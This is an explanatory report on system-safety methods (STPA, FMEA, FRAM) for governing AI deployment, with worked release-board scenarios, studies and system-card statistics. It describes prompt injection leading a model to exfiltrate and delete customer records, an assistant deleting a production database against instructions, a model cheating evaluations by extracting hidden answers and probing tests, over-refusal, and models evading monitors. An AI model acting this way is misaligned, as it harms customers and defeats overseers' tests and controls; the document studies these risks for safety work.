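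In the handbook's method, analysts work out what feedback each controller needs from its responsibilities. If the board is responsible for restricting a model when a safeguard stops working, it has to know which safeguards each permission depends on and whether each one is currently working. A board that sees only test results from before release meets Ashby's fourth condition at release but not afterwards. Analysts sometimes find such gaps just by drawing the diagram.

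Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can appear in such a diagram twice, as a process that people control and as a controller of something else. The release board's model is a controlled process, but once it starts changing a customer's database, it also controls the database. A full analysis would examine the model's commands as well as the board's.

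STPA identifies four types of **unsafe control action**, each of which can lead to a hazard: the controller does not give a needed action, gives an action when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, such as a restriction. Analysts describe each unsafe control action by stating the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. They then restate it as a constraint on the controller.

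| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The board does not restrict a model when a safeguard that one of its permissions depends on has stopped working. [H-1] | The board must remove a permission when a safeguard it depends on stops working. |
| Given | The board approves a model with permission to change customers' live databases when no safeguard covers that permission. [H-1] | The board must not approve a permission that no safeguard covers. |
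| Wrong time or order | The board withdraws a model more than 24 hours after outsiders have found a way past all its safeguards. [H-1] | The board must withdraw the model within 24 hours of outsiders finding a way past all its safeguards. |
| Wrong duration | The board lifts a restriction before engineers have repaired the safeguard whose loss made it necessary. [H-1] | The board must keep the restriction until engineers have repaired the safeguard. |

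The context has to describe the real situation, not what the controller believes. The 24 hours in the third constraint (a placeholder that a real analysis would replace) therefore start when outsiders find the way past the safeguards, whether or not the board knows. If the monitoring team needs 12 hours to notice and four to investigate and report, the board has eight hours left to meet, decide and act. A board that meets once a week cannot keep to this constraint, however good its members' judgement is.

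The handbook calls the four types provably complete. That seems right, because a command is either absent or present, and a command that is present can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But this proves only that every unsafe control action belongs to one of the four types, so analysts still have to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe.

In the last step, analysts identify loss scenarios, which describe why each unsafe control action might happen. The controller may break down, follow a bad decision rule, receive a harmful instruction from another controller, or have a wrong process model. In an example from the handbook, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage on landing because the anti-skid system makes the wheel-speed signal drop briefly to zero, and the brake controller wrongly registers that the aircraft has stopped.

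The release board can also approve too much, or fail to restrict a model, even when everyone follows the rules and every program works as specified.

*Scenario 1: the board approves a permission that no safeguard covers.* In May the evaluators test a monitor, a program that reads each of the model's sessions and stops any that look harmful. It stops every harmful task they try, and they report this accurately. In June the product team gives the model a notebook that carries over between sessions so that it can resume long jobs. The team only has to notify the board of new permissions, and the notebook is not one. In July the board relies on the evaluators' report and lets the model change customers' live databases. The model can now spread a harmful task over several sessions that each look harmless, so the monitor stops none of them. An attacker hides instructions in a customer's files,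 and the model copies the customer's records to the attacker and then deletes them.

*Scenario 2: the board does not restrict a model that has lost a safeguard.* A security company uses the model to test its own network and asks the developer for two exceptions. On Monday, one team turns off the filter that blocks hacking requests. The rules allow this if the customer's model has no internet access, and the register of customers' settings shows that it has none. On Tuesday, another team gives the same model internet access. The rules allow this if the filter is on, and the register, which updates every Friday, still shows that it is. Each team sends the board a correct monthly count of its exceptions, but neither count shows that one customer has both. The model can now attack computers anywhere, and a test of the company's own network spreads to a neighbour's network.

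The rule about permissions was adequate until the notebook existed, and each team's rule would have been adequate if only that team could have changed the customer's settings, so the problem was not simply a mistake by the people who wrote the rules. According to Leveson, Leplat found a similar pattern in the steel industry, where two-thirds of the technical incidents that damaged equipment occurred in areas where different groups' activities overlapped, although these areas were a small part of the whole.

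The scenarios lead to more specific constraints. To prevent Scenario 1, the evaluators must list the conditions under which a safeguard passed its tests, such as "nothing carries over between sessions", and the board's approval must lapse if any of those conditions changes. To prevent Scenario 2, the register must update before an exception takes effect, and the software that applies exceptions must not allow unfiltered hacking requests together with internet access. Scenario 2 also shows that A and S must include combinations of permissions, because safeguards may cover two permissions separately but not together.

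Analysts also have to consider commands that are correct but have no effect. The board might withdraw a model while thousands of its agents are partway through long jobs. If the deployment team's switch blocks only new jobs, the old ones continue. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can run their own copies. The board can still vote to withdraw the model, but the board no longer meets Ashby's second condition.

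All of this assumes that somebody can establish what the model can do and which safeguards work against it. STPA can identify what the board needs to know, but it does not provide a way to find out. Barrett and colleagues similarly say that their framework does not attempt to solve alignment or decide whether developers should train more capable systems, and they leave open whether it would work for systems far more capable than today's.

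### Which remedies come first?

System safety engineers try first to eliminate a hazard, then to control it, and only then to limit the damage. Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* quotes the US military standard as requiring programmes to eliminate or control hazards throughout a system's life. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) says that the most effective measures remove hazards or make them much less likely without relying on backups. Its examples include replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one and giving wires plugs that fit only the right socket.

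The developer could eliminate the hazard by not giving the model permission to change live databases. The model could work on a copy of the database, and the customer's staff could decide which changes to transfer. To control the hazard, the developer could build an interlock, a device or program that makes a forbidden combination impossible. The interlock would switch the permission off unless a current test showed that a safeguard covered it. To limit the damage, the developer could keep hourly backups and cap the number of records the model may change each hour. With a cap of 1,000 and a monitoring team that notices trouble within three hours, the customer would have to restore at most 3,000 records.

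The first option, elimination, usually reduces usefulness the most, and a developer that sells a database agent will not want to remove its access to databases. But unlike the other remedies, elimination doesn't require anyone to keep an accurate, up-to-date picture of the safeguards around a permission, because the model never has that permission. An interlock works only while its test still reflects how people use the model, so it can become less effective over time, like any other control. Limiting the damage works only if someone notices the problem in time and the damage is reversible. In Scenario 1, a backup can restore the deleted records, but it cannot get back the copies that the attacker took.

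## What have these hazard analyses found, in AI and in other industries?

Leveson claims in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, whereas engineers used to discover them only once a system was in operation. Researchers have tested this in a few small studies by having people analyse the same system with different methods and comparing what they found. Much of the other evidence comes from organisations that used STPA on their own systems and were pleased with the results.

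### Comparisons with older methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They had found no earlier experiment that compared STPA with either method. In FMEA, analysts list the ways each component of a system can fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole system.

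Their participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of them studying for a master's degree and few with any experience of safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven on three systems: a controller for train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, and between them the groups applied every method to every system. After two hours of training in a method, a group had two hours to apply it and agree on a list of safety requirements for the software.

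| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA's lead in effectiveness over both other methods was statistically significant. But the first column gives each method's share of all the requirements the groups wrote down, which is why it adds up to 100%. Nobody had a list of correct answers, so a group could score well by writing many requirements, whether or not they would prevent an accident. The second column slightly favors STPA, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based their types of requirement partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws. FMEA came close to STPA on that measure.

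Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is the most thorough of the three methods and the slowest. But by their averages, STPA produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with a longer session. The results come from nine lists written by beginners, three for each method, and experienced analysts might do better with a method they have used for years.

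Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) found much less difference in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They compared a new FMEA with an STPA from one of their earlier studies, both of a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Eleven of STPA's hazards had no counterpart in the FMEA, and eight of FMEA's had none in the STPA. (Their diagram gives nine for STPA, but their item-by-item comparison has eleven.) STPA found two interaction hazards that FMEA missed, while FMEA found none that STPA missed. But most of the hazards that only STPA found involved software errors, and FMEA found plenty of other software-error hazards. STPA gave a fuller account of causes, especially late or missing signals between components.

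The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Two of STPA's hazards were broad enough to cover two of FMEA's each, so FMEA found 19 hazards when each of those pairs is counted as one. STPA found 11 of those 19, or 58%. If STPA found the same share of all hazards, its 22 hazards imply a total of about 38. The two methods found 30 between them, so both would have missed about eight. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, from how many fish in a second catch were also in the first. The true number of missed hazards is probably higher, because some hazards are hard to find by any method.

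In 2014, Leveson and several colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's recommended process by analysing an aircraft's wheel brakes. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that the industry's process omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Leveson's theory predicts an advantage in these areas, but she was testing her own method.

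The comparisons give engineers a good reason to add STPA to their existing methods, but much less reason to drop those methods, since FMEA found eight hazards that STPA did not. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has sponsored a project in which experts from several aviation and space agencies applied STPA to real systems and considered whether it should stand alone or complement current approaches. Sulaman and colleagues' results suggest that it should complement them.

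### Google's analyses of its own services

Google tried STPA on its own software in a pilot described in 2021 by Google engineer Tim Falzone and handbook co-author John Thomas. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and identified defects whose discovery at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

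Google's engineers count an outage as a loss, so in their analyses the unsafe outcome is often that the service as a whole becomes unreliable, which can happen even when its parts work as designed. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article published by the computing association USENIX, describes such an outage from 2021. Google sets quotas of computing resources for some kinds of internal software, and a program called the rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The rightsizer received usage figures that were too low for a critical service and calculated a new quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it did not notify anyone that a reduction was pending. When the new quota took effect, it caused a significant outage.

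Google's engineers had paid much more attention to the rightsizer's calculations than to the figures it relied on. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that this is common, and that STPA highlights it because analysts have to trace feedback as well as commands. They report finding hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems, with each analysis taking a few engineer-weeks.

All of this is Google's account of its own work, and Google did not publish a comparison. Good engineers who spent a few weeks examining a complex system would probably find problems whatever method they used. The claim about four major incidents also depends on hindsight, because it's easier to recognise a defect as the cause of an outage after the outage. Thomas is not independent either, since in March 2026 he was still teaching the method with two Google employees in a workshop session, *STPA Hazard Analysis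 Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026).

Google's experience with training is in some ways more informative because it includes setbacks. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that two days were too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure. They struggled most with the level of detail, since a typical diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes representing millions of lines of code, and someone has to decide what each box includes. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. About half the people who registered for the first workshop came, and most attendees never analyzed their own system. The good results may therefore be due in large part to a few experts.

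### The first applications to AI

Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at McGill University, and several colleagues interviewed practitioners in 2023, and she then tried STPA on AI systems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses three systems: a Dutch hospital algorithm that estimates which premature babies are likely to develop sepsis, a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes, and a group of image generators that let artists make storyboards from written descriptions. A doctor makes the final decision in the sepsis case, but the insulin system is meant to act without a person's approval.

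Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA carried over to all three, with some adaptation. They wrote up the changes as guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as a loss from an AI system such as an image generator, whereas everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash. Another is that analysts cannot always tell what a model can do or why it produced a given output. This is a bigger problem for an image generator than for a simple statistical formula, which is far easier to inspect.

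Rismani and colleagues report that the method helped them find hazards that build up from several small problems, recognise social causes of harm, trace each harm to somebody who could reduce it, and keep watching for new hazards. These are their own reflections on three cases, and they did not run a second method on the same systems. The cases also varied in depth. Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months to study the insulin system, but relied mainly on one preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis algorithm.

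None of these systems could change its developer's own software, an ability that is one of the main worries about frontier models. Barrett and colleagues used STAMP to list flawed beliefs that could lead people to lose control of AI, and Mylius applied STPA to the risk of a frontier developer losing intellectual property. The most detailed analysis of how a frontier developer governs itself came out in 2026.

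### A frontier developer rebuilt from public documents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a company that lets an AI agent write and change its internal code. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm.

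They had no access to a real developer's operations, so they constructed a generic developer. Their main sources were the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on individual models, California's law on frontier AI, and the European Union's AI Act. They assumed this developer had many safeguards, including monitoring, human review of code, and limits on what the agent could access, and asked which risks remained.

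Carlucci and colleagues used three methods. The first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is related to STPA but is meant for systems that exist only as a plan. The analyst collects everything in the plan about who may do what, and based on what information, then checks whether each control loop is complete. If the sources do not name a controller, the analyst records a gap instead of guessing. In a second pass, the analyst compares the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marks each requirement as met, violated or unknown. Each "unknown" becomes something the company should disclose.

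The first pass produced about 50 items. The sources described technical safeguards in some detail but often left out who was responsible for governing them. Four tasks had no named owner:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The second is the most surprising, because California law requires developers to do it, and outsiders ought to be able to check that they have. The documents also described four automated safeguards but did not identify who wrote the rules each one enforced. Reviewers assessed each change separately, so nobody was clearly responsible for noticing that many small changes had together made the rules much looser.

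Carlucci and colleagues also found that one named official could widen a model's deployment by allowing temporary internal use before a full audit, but they found no official with matching authority to narrow it. This partly repeats the earlier finding that nobody owned the decision to pause or restrict a model, but the contrast makes it more worrying. Deployments will tend to grow if one official can approve widening them but people must first work out who may decide to narrow them.

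The second method was STPA itself. Carlucci and colleagues identified eight hazards. In one, the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do, which closely resembles the hazard in the release board example. They highlight the case where an order to stop an agent comes after the agent has done harm. Like a release board that meets only once a week, the people responsible may judge the situation correctly and still act too late. The company would then need to shorten its decision procedure or authorise someone to act before the procedure was complete.

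The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), comes from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. It deals with harm that arises when several activities vary within their normal range at the same time. At the generic developer, one set of policies governs how engineers use the agent, what the agent may do, how staff review its work and how monitors watch it. Over the months, people have sensible reasons to grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the volume of work grows. Pressure to work faster, reduce the number of alerts and trust a tool that has behaved well affects every control, so the controls weaken together.

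For example, suppose a harmful change has to get past four independent checks, each of which misses one in ten. One harmful change in 10,000 gets through. If each check drifts until it misses two in ten, one in 625 gets through (0.2⁴). A manager watching any single check would see its misses double, and would have no reason to suspect that the whole system now lets through 16 times as many harmful changes. If the checks also share blind spots, even more will get through.

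A new model can suddenly produce the same mismatch. If the company upgrades the agent but keeps the rules and monitoring it designed for the old one, those controls can become inadequate even if nobody relaxes them.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers regularly report figures that could reveal drift, such as the number and age of exceptions to the rules and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. They suggest publishing summaries and giving an auditor the full data in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

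### How far can outsiders rely on the findings?

Public documents describe how a company intends to work. Carlucci and colleagues note that an owner missing from the public record may exist inside the company. Relying on public documents is a bigger problem for FRAM, because its users are supposed to observe people at work, which Carlucci and colleagues could not do. Their account of drift is plausible and matches what Rasmussen and Leveson say about other industries, but it remains a prediction about AI developers until someone measures it.

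A generic developer built from several companies' documents may appear to have an official for a task even if only one company's documents name one. The method can therefore hide gaps in particular companies, and it can also suggest gaps that some of them have filled. Applying the findings to one company would require repeating the analysis with that company's own documents and, ideally, its records.

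The findings may also depend on the analysts, who have to decide where the system ends, who counts as a controller, and which scenarios belong together. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts using the same sources would produce different diagrams and hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, whose purpose is to make such judgements open to inspection. That is a fair defence of an analysis used as a source of ideas, but a weaker one if a regulator uses it to decide whether a company may release a model, because the company could choose the analyst.

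No one can show that an analysis is complete, because analysts may leave out a command, a controller or a context. Carlucci and colleagues also point out that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid its monitors would break that assumption, and many people who worry about loss of control have this kind of agent in mind.

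Some of the findings may not require control theory. An auditor with a list of tasks could ask who owns each one, and would notice the four without owners. The control structure is more clearly useful for finding the missing power to narrow deployment and the policies that weaken several safeguards together, because an auditor who examined each task separately could easily overlook both.

### Language models as analysts

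STPA is laborious. Leveson and Thomas say in the *STPA Handbook* that it takes less time than its rivals, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) repeats the claim, but the Stuttgart students found it the slowest of the three. Several groups now use language models to do part of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose loss scenarios and another sort them into groups, and they warn that this may have influenced which scenarios they considered.

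*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists what can go wrong when a model drafts a safety analysis. The model may cite a standard that doesn't exist, or write a constraint that nobody can test, such as "the system should be safe". There may also be no record of which instructions and model version produced the result. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool to reduce these problems, and used STPA on the tool itself to work out the rules it should follow.

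The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and the four types of unsafe control action. Three controllers with five commands each would give 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 entries. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. But the model also draws up the list of controllers and commands. If it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no entries for it, and the finished analysis looks just as complete.

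The choice of model makes a large difference. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 rules about how to write an analysis and all eight rules about managing the tool. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the first group and three of the second. In tests with models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some of this range may come from differences between the systems, but the count would still be hard to use as a measure of how thorough an analysis is. Tetteh and colleagues also report that one promising early result disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed conditions.

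Comparing several models' analyses can reveal omissions, but Kim and colleagues found that models tend to make the same mistakes, so the analyses may all omit the same hazard. People who know how the organisation really works still need to check the control structure, preferably before the model fills in hundreds of entries based on it.

### Should analysts estimate probabilities?

STPA does not rank its findings by likelihood. FMEA does offer a ranking. In the version that Sulaman and colleagues used, analysts rate each failure from 1 to 5 for severity (B), probability (A) and detectability (E), and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number:

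RPN = B × A × E

The result lies between 1 and 125, but it is hard to defend. A possible crash with the lowest probability rating gets the same number as a harmless failure with the highest probability rating, if their detectability ratings are equal. The probability ratings of 1 and 5 stand for 0.01% and 50%, so the formula treats a 5,000-fold difference as a fivefold one. Sulaman and colleagues also describe a detectability scale on which 5 means that existing controls will very probably catch the cause, so better detection raises the risk number. FMEA users normally give higher ratings to causes that are harder to detect.

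A better formula would not satisfy Leveson, who argues that the probabilities for new, software-intensive systems cannot be known in advance. A new design has no operating history, and nobody can assign a probability to a flaw that nobody has thought of. She cites evaluations in which assessments differed by factors of thousands, and these support her argument at least for current practice.

A developer with ten engineers and 100 scenarios has to choose which scenarios to address first. If two scenarios would cause equally serious losses and take the same effort to prevent, it makes sense to start with the one that seems more likely. An engineer who refuses to give a probability still makes this judgement, but colleagues find it harder to question because it is unstated. People can also check written estimates later against what happened, which is how weather forecasters improve.

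Quantitative risk modelling tries to make such estimates less arbitrary by splitting a scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplying. Carlucci and colleagues report that SaferAI, a French AI safety organisation, has done this for criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, analysts can use a standard public catalogue of attack methods and decades of data on real attacks. Jakub Kryś, one of Carlucci's co-authors, works at SaferAI and contributed to that research. The team still concluded that the approach does not yet work for loss of control, because there is no agreed way to divide it into steps, it has never happened on a catastrophic scale, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to supply the inputs.

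Uncertainty also grows quickly with the number of steps. If a scenario has five steps and each estimate is off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent and partly cancel, the typical error is about a factor of 12. An estimate this uncertain can still distinguish a one-in-ten risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

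A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. If an agent has worked through a million sessions without a serious loss of control, the true rate could still be three in a million, because at that rate a million sessions would pass without an incident about 5% of the time (exp(−3) ≈ 0.05). Over 100 million sessions, that rate would produce about 300 incidents. The calculation also assumes that the next model behaves like the last one, which is the assumption people worry about most.

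Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings, but their reason differs from Leveson's. They think that a developer with records of incidents, alerts and reviews could set priorities, while outsiders working from public documents would only create a false impression of precision. The two positions are easier to reconcile for risks involving events that happen often enough to measure. A developer can count how often staff grant exceptions or miss alerts, and it can test its forecasts against the next month's figures. It cannot do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened, so it would do better to start with the severity of the loss and ask whether it can eliminate the hazard, since neither step requires a probability.

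## When do evaluation scores measure reliability and not safety?

Frontier developers publish many test scores in the system card they release with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, covers hacking, knowledge of biological weapons, refusals, resistance to manipulation, and behaviour in simulated jobs. Most such scores are reliability figures in the engineers' sense, because they give the share of trials in which the model did what the testers required. Whether a score also bears on safety depends on which hazard it concerns and what else has to be true.

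### Four kinds of score

Most numbers in system cards measure one of four things, and drawing a conclusion about safety from each requires a different assumption.

| What the score measures | Hazard it bears on | Assumption that would make it a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | A customer's data or systems contain harmful changes | Every harmful action also counts as a failed task, and failures are rare enough for the harm they do |
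| Refusal of forbidden requests | Somebody who intends harm has instructions for causing it | People who want such help ask for it as the testers did, and give up after a refusal |
| Resistance to misuse | An attacker controls what the model does | Real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers |
| Rate of unwanted behaviour | The model acts beyond its authority | The simulated situations resemble real ones, and the model behaves the same way in both |

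Task success is the evaluation score least related to safety. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A success rate would count that as one failed task, the same as an answer in the wrong format. On dangerous tasks, such as helping people make chemical or biological weapons, low success rates are reassuring, provided the testers got the model's best effort. Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 could help people make known weapons of these kinds but not new ones.

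Refusal rates are closer to measuring safety, but less so when an attacker can try repeatedly. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the rules, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that the newer model refuses such requests "more reliably", and the figures support this, since the share of harmful responses fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. But if an attacker makes 100 attempts, each with an independent probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls only from 94% for Opus 4 to 71% for Opus 4.1. Real attempts are not independent, so these probabilities may be too high if a model keeps refusing a request it has refused once, or too low if the attacker learns from each refusal.

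A model can also refuse too much. Anthropic reports that in some hacking-related tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. The new model became safer in one respect but less useful, like the delivery robot that stops every few metres.

Test results for resistance to misuse depend on which safeguards were running. When Anthropic tested models as agents, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The result describes the model as a component, so it doesn't show that the product is unsafe or that the missing safeguards would compensate for the model's low refusal rate.

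Rates of unwanted behaviour come closest to measuring a safety constraint directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs models through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it had been given or do something hard to reverse. These results are useful information about the model as a component. Kroll and colleagues class benchmark scores for "safety" and "alignment" with accuracy scores, which responsible developers need but which do not establish safety on their own.

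### How much can a clean record show?

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests for some harmful behaviour and never sees it. As with the agent that had a million clean sessions, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n tests would all come out clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%. If people then use the model ten million times, the tests are compatible with as many as 30,000 harmful events. The true number could also be zero. To bring the bound down to one event in ten million uses, the developer would need 30 million clean tests.

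Even this bound holds only if the tests are independent and the grader scores them correctly. If the developer made the 1,000 tests by changing names and details in 20 basic scenarios, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, there are effectively only 20 tests and the bound rises to about 14%. If the grader, often another language model, misses half the harmful responses at random, the bound doubles. If it always misses one kind of harmful response, the tests set no limit on how often that kind occurs. This is a practical concern, because Kim and colleagues found that models accept wrong answers they would also have given.

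Engineers met the same difficulty with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

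Finding and fixing bugs does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and at ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. A developer who patches a model after each round of testing probably faces a similar problem, since the common faults are fixed first.

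Unlike the engineers of 1993, AI developers can run huge numbers of copies of a system. With a million copies, 10¹⁰ hours of testing would take just over a year. Butler and Finelli allow that testing can show very low failure rates for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them fast. But they also point out that testers have to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking the outputs is probably the harder part of testing a language model on a complicated task.

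Their argument still allows some useful measurements. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they never try. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are fairly modest. These positions are compatible. Testing can show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one session in 1,000. That result is useful if each incident wastes an hour of someone's time, but much less useful if a single incident could be catastrophic.

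### When use differs from the test

The 3/n rule applies only if real uses resemble the tests. This matters especially for software because, as Butler and Finelli explain, a program does not wear out, and for a given input and internal state it is either right or wrong. Its failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. The same program can therefore have different failure rates on different streams of inputs.

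Suppose the 1,000 clean tests cover ordinary office work, but 1% of real sessions involve something the testers left out, such as a file that contains instructions from an attacker. If the model does something harmful in half of those sessions, the overall rate of harmful events is at least 0.5%, or 50,000 in ten million uses. That is above the 0.3% bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly from the test results. A hundred thousand more clean tests of office work would lower the calculated bound to 0.003% without changing the actual rate.

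Boeing made a similar mistake with a flight-control subsystem on the 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the new aircraft. That record was evidence of the subsystem's reliability in the tanker, but the MAX differed in important ways that Boeing did not communicate to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

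An AI model's circumstances change more easily than an aircraft's. Customers connect it to new tools and give it longer jobs. In the release board's case, for example, a notebook that carried over between sessions made an accurate test report misleading. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Three time horizons for one model

The time horizon, from the non-profit research group METR, is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

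In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from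 OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

All three figures come from the same behaviour, and they differ because of the requirement used to score it. The cheating runs are successes if the requirement is only to produce an answer that passes, but failures if it also includes following the rules of the task. The same problem came up with the leaking chemical plant.

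The standard rule is sensible for measuring ability, but it doesn't make the time horizon a safety score. It counts a run as a failure whether the model gives up or breaks into the test system. For safety, the rate and severity of the break-ins matter more than the horizon and need to be measured separately.

Even as a measure of reliability, a 50% horizon is very lenient. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of task length, as in NIST's exponential formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. For a model with a 270-hour horizon, the limit would be about four hours. METR's measurements need not follow this formula, but it shows that the tasks a model can do dependably may be far shorter than those it can do half the time.

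METR also found the cheating reassuring in one respect. Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught related incidents inside the company, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if future models showed much less unwanted behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A falling rate of detected misbehaviour could therefore mean that models misbehave less or that they hide it better, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

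### Does reliability include safety?

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on AI safety benchmarks with their general capability, and found that the two rose together on a good number of the benchmarks. They warned of "safetywashing", or presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful, since a more capable model may be less likely to misread an instruction. But if capability gains alone would have raised the score, the improvement is poor evidence that the developer did any work on safety.

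Rabanser and colleagues looked for a similar gap between capability and reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the 26 tasks whose answers other researchers had verified. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made some of the tools fail.

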